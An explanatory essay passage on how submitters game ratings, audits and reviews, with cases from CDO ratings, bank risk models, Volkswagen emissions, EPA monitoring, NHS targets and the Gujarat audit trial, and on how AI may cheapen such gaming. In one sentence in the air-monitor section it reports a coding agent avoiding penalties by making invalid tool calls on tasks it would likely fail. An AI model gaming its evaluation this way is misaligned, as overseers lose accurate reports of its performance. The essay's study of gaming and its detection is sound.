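In the 2000s, issuers sought these ratings for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling securities in layers, called tranches. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after those below it have lost everything. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes a typical deal from 2003. It bought $300 million of assets, mostly loans below investment grade, and 79% of its funding came from a AAA tranche. The other 21% would absorb losses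 before that tranche did. The top tranche of such a deal is safer than the average loan in the pool, so a higher rating can be legitimate, but it is hard to work out how much safer the tranche is.

S&P started from the seven-year default rate of AAA corporate bonds, which was 0.14%. It then simulated the pool to find a level of defaults that the pool had at most a 0.14% chance of exceeding. A tranche qualified for AAA if it could still pay in full after that many defaults. For the median AAA tranche, this level was about 41% of the pool.

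Issuers did not need a decision record to learn this rule, because S&P gave them its rating software free of charge, which in effect let them practice against the gatekeeper's own review. The software even calculated how much collateral an issuer could remove, or had to add, to provide "just enough" support for a given grade.

Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 531 CDOs backed mainly by corporate loans. About 71% of their value had a AAA rating, although the loans behind them had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade. About 63% of the deals used one of just four combinations of tranches. They suspect that issuers followed a standard template to get the highest rating at the lowest cost, though uniform deals were also easier for investors to compare. In the underwriters' simulations, the median AAA tranche could withstand defaults of 48.5%, comfortably above the required level, but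 the median BBB tranche could withstand only 28.2%, about two percentage points above the required 26.2%.

The rating method was most fragile in its assumptions about how often borrowers default together. From December 2005, S&P's software assumed a correlation of 0.15 between companies in the same sector and 0.05 between companies in different sectors. To see how much this matters, suppose that each loan in a large pool has a 14% chance of default. In a standard simple model, the chance that more than a share d of the loans default is

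Φ[(Φ⁻¹(0.14) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(d)) / √ρ]

where ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.05, a tranche that can withstand defaults of 33.6% has a 0.14% chance of failing, so it just earns its AAA.

| True correlation | Chance that the same tranche fails |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 5.8% |

If the true correlation is 0.20, the tranche is about 40 times as likely to fail as its grade implies, even though the issuer has reported every loan accurately.

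The ratings failed on a large scale. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counts more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, with 500 tranches falling by more than ten grades. Over 2007 and 2008, more than 11,000 downgrades affected securities that had been AAA. The paper offers anecdotal evidence that a main cause was relying too heavily on models that neglected economy-wide correlation. Because the deals were so alike, any mistake in the model was repeated in many of them. However, the worst losses came from CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets. The corporate-loan deals, where the evidence of fitting to the software is strongest, had not suffered comparable downgrades by early 2009.

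Issuers' use of the model is also only part of the explanation, because the agencies often gave better ratings than their models supported. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared one leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of its main model. According to the paper's 2009 draft, the AAA share of a deal was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. For the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the agency allowed an average AAA share of 69.4%, compared with the 42.6% the model implied. Deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, and features such as insurance or an experienced manager did not explain the adjustments.

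The agency also departed from its own standard for default risk. Of the AAA tranches issued between January 1997 and March 2007, only 1.4% met the published AAA standard, and over 90% met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have received an average rating of BBB.

New deals began to meet the standard around April 2007, ten years into the data and only months before CDOs began to suffer large losses. The agency's follow-up reports on older deals kept using the looser standard. However, Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department that monitored existing deals used less favourable assumptions than the department that rated new ones. They also found that deals with a more favourable initial rating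 were more likely to be downgraded later. The two departments had different financial incentives. Keeping the model secret would have made it harder for issuers to fit deals to it, but would not have stopped the agency from overriding the result.

### Choosing the examiner

Issuers could also choose who rated their deals. Griffin and Tang report that if an underwriter and an agency couldn't agree on a rating, the underwriter could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. An underwriter could often use free software to predict the result before asking for a rating.

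Some issuers appear to have used this choice. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency, and by S&P in particular, were more likely to be downgraded. In December 2005, almost two years before the mass downgrades, S&P updated its criteria and warned of possible downgrades in 18 deals. According to an NBER summary, also titled *The Credit Rating Crisis*, 14 of them had ratings only from S&P. But the warning could also mean that S&P's model was too generous, whether or not issuers had shopped around. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping, so shopping is unlikely to explain most of the collapse.

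Letting applicants choose their examiner can do a lot of damage even when every examiner is equally strict. Suppose the road office stops judging bidders and instead accepts a certificate from any of five private bodies. Each body passes 90% of good firms and 10% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If firms can apply to all five and show only a pass, nearly every good firm gets a certificate, but so do 41% of bad firms (1 − 0.9⁵). With 30 good firms in every 100, only 51% of certified firms are good, compared with 79% when each firm has one attempt. In practice, the bodies would tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. The office could avoid most of the damage by assigning each firm a certifier or requiring firms to disclose their rejections.

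### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In 2007, Germany adopted Basel II, an international standard that let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

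Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks might lend to the same firm when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared banks' estimates of the same quantity for the same firm in the same year, and found that they were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement.

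From 2008 to 2012, loans whose estimates affected capital had lower estimates than other loans at the same banks, 1.8% on average compared with 2.6%, but they defaulted slightly more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

The understatement was greatest for loans that the banks classified as safest. The capital formula is steepest there, so a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

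| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual default rate relative to estimate | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimate | Using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

At actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm than better-capitalized banks.

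Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Default estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, and a sudden fall would have attracted the supervisor's attention. But by 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that banks had less incentive to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower when its accounts did not reflect them. The approved model could then stay the same while the information entered into it got worse.

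A supervisor would have struggled to prove this from one bank's loans. The median estimated default rate was 0.38%, and a rate 29% lower is 0.27%. Telling those rates apart would take about 42,000 loans in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for bids. Behn and colleagues could detect the pattern because Germany's central bank keeps a register of large loans from every bank.

The banks had to validate their models every year, but the bias was still there in 2012, the last year of the data. Revising the rules can even make the problem worse. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) reports that a rule change meant to better capture US banks' market risk was followed by 50% more underreporting.

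A later international reform limits how much a bank can gain from using its own model. According to Credit Benchmark, a company that sells credit data, the model's risk weights can't fall below 72.5% of those from the simpler standard method. In Behn and colleagues' study, the standard method required €8 of capital per €100 of unsecured corporate loans. If the limit applied separately to the safest group in the table, the requirement would rise from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 implied by actual defaults. The drawback is that a bank whose loans really were that safe would also have to hold €5.80.

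### When the gatekeeper's own staff do the fitting

Officials can fit a case to a rule too. Until July 2006, Czech public bodies had to award contracts through auctions. A reform then let them invite at least five firms of their choice to bid if the contract's expected value was below a threshold. For construction, the threshold was 20 million Czech crowns (about $1 million). The officials who wanted the contract also set its expected value. Engineers' standard cost estimates were not binding, and firms could bid more than the expected value.

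Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then clustered just below the thresholds. The number of contracts less than 250,000 crowns below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services, after allowing for officials' habit of choosing round numbers. They estimate that officials adjusted the value of about 11% of the contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. The pattern appeared within six months for goods and services, and from 2007 for construction.

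The threshold was written into the law, so officials did not need to infer it from past decisions. The law did not require an independent check of the estimated contract value, and contracts kept clustering just below the threshold until the data end in 2010. After the reform, construction contracts just below the threshold were three times as likely as before to go to firms that could hide their owners. When such a firm won one of these contracts, the price was also higher relative to the expected value. The Czech government later restricted anonymous company ownership.

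That pattern suggests favouritism, but the data don't cover the quality of the work or the time the simpler procedure saved. Palguta and Pertold also cite research in which officials with more discretion chose suppliers faster and got results that were no worse. The pile-up shows that officials avoided the auction but doesn't show why. An official might set a value just below the threshold to help a friend, or to avoid months of paperwork for a road that needs repair.

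### What AI makes cheaper

None of these cases involved AI submitters, but the CDO issuers did use software to search for structures that would pass. AI extends this kind of search to rules written in ordinary language. Suppose a firm has ten choices about how to arrange a project, each with two options, such as which of two companies signs the contract and whether to split the work. That gives 1,024 combinations. If an adviser needs two hours to work out how the rules would treat each one, the search takes about a year of full-time work. An AI system that took a minute for each could finish in about 17 hours, without seeing any past decisions.

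Carrying out the arrangement can still be expensive. The issuer of the 2003 CDO had to buy $300 million of assets and find investors to put up $23.25 million that would absorb the first losses. A new construction firm has to find an owner willing to sell a dormant company and get the sale signed. AI can draft the documents, but it can't supply the loans or the seller's consent. These steps limit how many submitters can use an arrangement and often leave records the gatekeeper can ask for.

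The German and Czech cases had much weaker limits, because the classification depended on a number that the bank or the official supplied. AI could help a submitter find the most favourable number that still looks reasonable and write a justification for it. Requiring someone to sign the estimate gives little protection if nobody can show it was wrong. A gatekeeper should therefore expect AI to make the most difference where submitters can change their classification without buying, building or giving up anything.

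Lower costs could also spread arbitrage to smaller submitters. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the model-based system, because it was expensive to set up. These were mostly the largest banks, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. If AI cut the cost of preparing and documenting such models, more banks could use them. That would reduce the large banks' advantage, but if the smaller banks' estimates were biased in the same way, more of the banking system would hold too little capital.

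The gatekeeper can run the same search. Before the road office publishes a rule, it can ask an AI system for the cheapest ways a firm with no experience could satisfy it. That search could well turn up the dormant company, and the office could then base the rule on the experience of the people who will do the work instead of the company's age.

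## What happens when audits and inspections become targets

A rule about the experience of the people who will do the work helps the road office only if someone later checks that those people did it. Audits and inspections do this by examining what happened, so a well-written document should be less effective against them. But an auditor can examine only a sample, usually follows a procedure that the audited party knows, and often depends on that party for the fee.

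Sampling does little harm as long as nobody can predict the sample. Suppose a contractor maintains 1,000 stretches of road, and an inspector checks 20 of them each year and fails the contractor if any is in bad condition. If the contractor can work out which 20, it can pass by maintaining only those. If the inspector picks the same number at random, the contractor has to keep about 995 in good condition to have a 90% chance of passing.

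### Volkswagen's emissions tests

US regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, inputs that "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

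During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The discovery came from testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the routes covered a variety of driving conditions in California, and two of the cars were also tested in the state regulator's laboratory.

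Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The engineers received about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal to Volkswagen at about $21 billion.

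The road measurements did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because diesel cars can also emit more on the road for other reasons. ICCT lists engine settings, broken parts, poor maintenance, tampering by owners and inadequate test procedures. When regulators asked about the difference, Volkswagen at first denied using software to cheat, and admitted it only in September 2015. Testing after the scandal found widespread excess emissions among European diesel cars, according to ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* (2023).

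A gatekeeper can act on such a difference before it knows the cause. If cars that pass in the laboratory are many times dirtier on the road, a pass is poor evidence of clean driving, whether or not anyone intended the difference. A procurement office that tests bidders' software on the same published examples every year has a similar weakness. It can check for a difference in results by adding examples that no bidder has seen.

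### Air monitors with a public calendar

Volkswagen's software had to detect the test, but polluters near many US air monitors could look up the dates, which the EPA publishes in advance. The EPA sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed them face costly restrictions on industry. Many monitors collect the particles on filters that staff have to handle and analyze. To save money, the EPA lets hundreds of sites measure only every sixth day. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily.

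*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure particle pollution on the five days between monitored days. Near 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The difference was over 7% when the county's average in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean.

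The monitoring schedule seems to have caused the difference. Zou found no such difference around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitoring site closed, the difference there disappeared. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had probably been cutting emissions on monitoring days rather than moving them to other days.

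The average difference of 1.6% is small, but the difference was largest where it could affect whether a county met the limit. The satellite observes the whole column of air once a day, so its percentages are only a rough guide to pollution at ground level. If the same percentages applied there, a county with a constant 7% difference and a true average of 15.8 micrograms per cubic metre would record an average just under the limit of 15.

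Local governments appear to have helped. On days with bad air, they can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and these warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Counties with large differences in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to have many wood product manufacturers, which normally use only about 60% of their capacity and so can easily reschedule production. The data can't show which factories did so.

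A random schedule might not prevent gaming because, as Zou notes, staff need time to prepare the filters, and local governments might pass on any dates they received in advance. More frequent monitoring may be enough. The difference was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero around monitors that ran every third day, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too.

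An agency that runs its own pollution monitor can turn it off when pollution is high. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of deliberately shutting down during a traffic jam in 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Cursor's coding agent similarly avoided penalties by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Gatekeepers should therefore check both what the readings show and when they are missing.

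### Hospital targets in England

In 2001, the British government began giving ratings of zero to three stars to trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals and ambulances. The ratings used about 50 measures, but a few key targets, including several for waiting times, mattered most. Managers of trusts with poor results faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

Reported waiting times fell quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department in 2002, compared with 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments did not use star ratings.

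Some of the improvement existed only in the records. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that they had. Faulty memories may explain part of that difference. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the trusts had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. Auditors also found that nine trusts had improperly altered nearly 6,000 waiting-list records, in some cases apparently on purpose.

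Other trusts met the targets without falsifying anything. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured emergency waiting times, much as polluters polluted less on monitored days.

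The worst documented harm came from a target that covered only new patients. A major hospital met this target for its eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmström and Milgrom described the same shift of effort towards measured tasks. No check of the hospital's figures for new patients would have revealed it. Hospitals' star ratings also had no detectable relationship with the quality of their adult intensive care.

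Part of the fall in waiting times was probably real, since the National Audit Office found evidence that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied. But nobody can say how large that part was, because much of the data came from the trusts themselves and no one checked it systematically. Bevan and Hood call this lack of checking an "audit hole". In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look because it wanted to report success. They recommend regular audits of the data and visits at random times.

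### The audit trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that changing how auditors work can make their reports more honest. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, for which an outside firm visits three times and measures emissions. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

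Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about $800. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The state regulator considered the reports useless and hardly read them.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year randomized trial of 473 factories. To find out how inaccurate the ordinary audits were, they left about half of the factories under the old system and, towards the end of the second year, sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of them. These later, independent checks are called back-checks.

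For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had therefore passed at least 88% of the factories that were over the limit (52 of every 59). A passing report raised the chance that a factory was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%, so it was almost worthless as evidence.

The auditors' figures also clustered just under the particle limit. Auditors reported 73% of factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one. The cluster alone would not have proved misreporting, because factories might spend just enough on pollution control to comply, but the back-checks ruled out that explanation.

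For 233 of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the 20% figure, but the visits were unannounced.
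- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

By the end of the second year, the auditors' reports were much closer to the back-checks:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
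| All readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the last two rows show that some auditors were still adjusting their figures. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported violations more often under the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

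About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from accurate reports. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

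The trial had too few factories to test each of the four changes alone, so it tested them as a package and their separate effects are unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could simply keep the higher fee. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

Two of the parts may have mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately. Neither comparison was randomized, so an office that adopts only the back-checks can't count on an 80% reduction. The 20% back-check rate isn't a general rule, because the rate an office needs depends on the penalty for a false report.

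Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Evidence from China suggests that such ties can form even when the audited party doesn't choose its auditor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines cities whose air monitors are run by firms assigned to them, and finds that air pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. A ban on such side contracts would be a sensible addition to random assignment.

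### Finding the weakness in a review

These failures have four main causes, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Weakness | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable timing | Results on expected and unexpected dates | Better results on expected dates |
| Predictable procedure | Results of the usual test and of an unfamiliar test of the same quality | Much better results in the usual test |
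| Dependent auditor | The auditor's findings and back-checks by someone with no ties to the audited party | More favourable findings from the auditor, especially just inside a limit |
| Narrow measure | Results that have a target and related results that have none | Results with a target improve while the others get worse |

The timing of inspections can be predictable even if nobody publishes a calendar. Suppose the road office inspects 40% of the contracts that end in spring, when its inspectors have time, and 10% of the rest. By the sample-size formula used earlier for bids, a vendor could detect this difference from about 58 contracts, half of them ending in spring. An AI system that prepares completion reports for many contractors would soon have that many. The office can look for such patterns by trying to predict last year's inspections from its own files.

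A review often has more than one of these weaknesses, and correcting one can leave the others in place. In Gujarat, the new system made auditors less dependent on the factories, but the factories still knew when the auditors would visit. They could run their pollution controls properly on those days, so that even an honest auditor would report low pollution, and turn them down afterwards.

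## Telling gaming from improvement, and measuring it

A factory that runs its pollution controls only during audits is gaming the audit, whereas installing better controls would be an improvement. Most changes to a written submission are harder to classify. A working test is whether the reviewer would still welcome the change if they knew exactly what the submitter changed and why.

A firm might add a detailed list of risks to its road bid. Reviewers would welcome the list if they learned that the firm had surveyed the roads and found those risks, but not if they learned that it had copied the list because bids with such lists pass more often. The text could be the same in both cases, which is why the test covers the reason for a change as well as the change.

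A 2005 version of Google's *Webmaster Guidelines* gives site owners two similar tests. The first is whether they would feel comfortable explaining to a competing site what they had done. The second is "Would I do this if search engines didn't exist?" The second test is too strict for bids, since nobody would write a bid if no office were going to read it.

### Changing a cause or changing a sign

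Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the distinction a formal basis. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Applicants notice this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers. If skilled people simply tend to contribute, the extra contributions change the company's verdict but not the applicants' skill. The improvement that a rule brings about is

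I = E[Y after applicants respond to the rule] − E[Y before]

where Y is true quality and E is the average over all applicants. A rule encourages improvement if I is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

A rule based only on a sign of quality can still encourage improvement. Miller and colleagues show that this happens when changing the sign and its cause together takes less effort than changing the sign alone. For a long time, the easiest way to write a convincing traffic plan may have been to visit the road and count the cars. Once an AI system can write a convincing plan without the visit, the same criterion starts to encourage gaming.

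Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a gatekeeper can prevent gaming by changing how it scores. They describe a student who can study, cheat on the test or look up homework answers online. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only the test mark, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to only the homework mark. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the grade is the average of the two marks, studying adds 2 points an hour and either shortcut adds 1.5, so the teacher can make studying the best option without seeing how the student spends the time.

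Now suppose the shortcuts get faster and add 5 points an hour. A student who divides an hour between them gains 2.5 points on each mark, which is more than studying gives. No grading rule that rewards higher marks can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the only obstacle of its kind, and that if studying can't be replaced in this way, some weighted sum of the marks will work. So if AI makes all ten sections of a bid easier to write than to back up, an office that scores them can't solve the problem by changing their weights.

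Whether an applicant games or improves also depends on how far they are from the pass mark. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can manipulate their score with little effort or put more effort into a real improvement, which tends to raise the score further. Applicants just below the pass mark need only a small gain, so manipulation is often the better choice for them. A gatekeeper that expects this sets a stricter pass mark, and more applicants then choose to improve. The result assumes that improvement raises scores more than manipulation does. If AI made manipulation raise scores more, applicants in the model would have no reason to improve.

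A stricter pass mark can also discourage improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank whose applicants can rearrange their credit card spending to look more creditworthy, or take a money-management course to become more creditworthy. In a simple version of the model, if the bank raises its pass mark by exactly the amount that applicants can fake, it lends only to qualified people, but it may lose the chance to turn unqualified applicants into qualified ones.

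All these models leave the gatekeeper to work out what causes quality. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as finding those causes, and past approvals alone can't identify them. Plausible guesses can be wrong. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive.

### Some hard cases

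Clearer prose doesn't make a firm better at maintaining roads, so by the formal definition it counts as gaming. Reviewers would usually welcome it anyway, because it helps them see what the firm can do. The working test works better here, since the review exists to identify good firms as well as to encourage them. But truly clearer prose should also expose a weak plan. If an edit raises the pass rate of bad bids at least as much as that of good ones, it isn't helping reviewers judge.

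Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether their AI edits to the presentation of papers were gaming. They say it depends on how far we trust human reviewers to look beyond presentation. Among papers that had failed to get into the conference, the edits raised the AI reviewer's score for 42% and lowered it for 19%. Among accepted papers, the figures were 33% and 24%. The edits therefore helped the apparently weaker papers more, as we would expect from gaming. But those papers may also have been harder to read, and so had more to gain from honest editing.

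A consultant's template helps reviewers find out whether a firm has a traffic plan if it reminds the firm to describe its plan, but makes this harder if it comes with a plan already written.

Leaving out an unfavourable fact can be gaming even when disclosing it is optional. Suppose the form asks for any three references, and a firm leaves out a contract that it finished a year late. Reviewers would want to know about that contract, so the omission fails the test. But the firm has broken no rule and its competitors probably do the same, so gaming isn't always misconduct. The office would do better to ask for each firm's three most recent contracts than to blame the firm.

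The test is least reliable when the rule itself is arbitrary. Suppose engineers with 20 years' experience founded the young firm that bought a dormant company to meet the road office's five-year rule. A reviewer attached to the rule would object, even though the rule was meant to find experienced contractors and had excluded one. The imagined reviewer should therefore be someone who cares about the purpose of the review. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling something gaming often involves a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They also cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them. If capable applicants keep working around a rule, the gatekeeper should first examine the rule.

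Reviewers rarely learn what a submitter changed or why. A gatekeeper still has four main ways to measure the effects of gaming across many submissions.

### Clustering just above a threshold

If submitters know the pass mark and can control their scores, some will aim just above it. To check for this, an office can count the submissions just above and just below the mark. Suppose 60 bids score within a point of it, 40 above and 20 below. If a bid were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

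Such a cluster shows that someone is aiming at the threshold, but not who or why. It may be an official, as with the Czech contract values, or a reviewer who raises a borderline bid to a passing score out of kindness. Submitters may also have made real improvements and stopped once they had done enough to pass. Comparing the scores with those from before the office announced the pass mark helps rule out clusters that were always there.

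Some clusters of scores result only from the arithmetic of the rating scale. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that ICLR reviewers in 2020 could give a paper only 1, 3, 6 or 8. Two such scores can never average 5, while two different pairs average 4.5 (3 and 6, or 1 and 8). A gap or pile-up that the scale produces next to a pass mark would not be evidence of gaming.

When people do the scoring, the absence of a cluster just above the pass mark isn't reassuring. A firm can choose a contract value to the nearest crown, but it can't predict a panel's score that precisely, so submissions fitted to the panel would spread out above the pass mark.

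### Results among approved submissions

How approved work turns out matters most. If the road office's false-pass rate rises from 10% to 30%, the share of good firms among its approved bidders falls from 79% to 56%. The office could detect that fall with about 60 completed contracts from each period, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for bids.

The office still wouldn't know the cause, because an influx of weak firms can lower that share just as much even if nobody has learned to fool it. Outside events can also affect results. A hard winter damages roads no matter who maintains them, so the office should compare contracts from different approval years over the same winter. If contractors report their own results and those results affect their next bid, they can learn to game the reports too.

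The main drawback is delay. When contracts run for five years, the office gets its evidence long after submitters have learned what passes. Rejected bids produce no results, so this measurement can't show how many good firms the office turned away.

### Usual reviewers and fresh reviewers

A fresh reviewer is a qualified reviewer whose decisions the submitter has had no chance to learn from. If submitters have tailored their bids to the usual panel, that panel should approve more of those bids than fresh reviewers do. But reviewers disagree even when nobody is gaming the review, so the office needs to know how much disagreement is normal.

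The best evidence on how often review committees disagree comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that sent some of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger 2021 experiment, in which the committees did not know that they were reviewing duplicates. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%.

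If two committees each approve a share p of submissions at random, they disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. The NeurIPS committees approved 22.7% of the papers on average, so random decisions would have led them to disagree on 35.1%. Their actual rate of disagreement was about a third lower. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements that the committees' notes marked as borderline, the rate fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

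Disagreement looks much worse if one counts only the approved papers. At NeurIPS, one committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other had accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of those that the other had rejected. An office that sent only its approved bids to a fresh panel and saw half of them fail might suspect gaming, when the cause could be ordinary noise. Fresh reviewers should therefore see a random sample of all submissions, including rejected ones.

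Very selective reviews are noisier still. The committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and agreed on only three.

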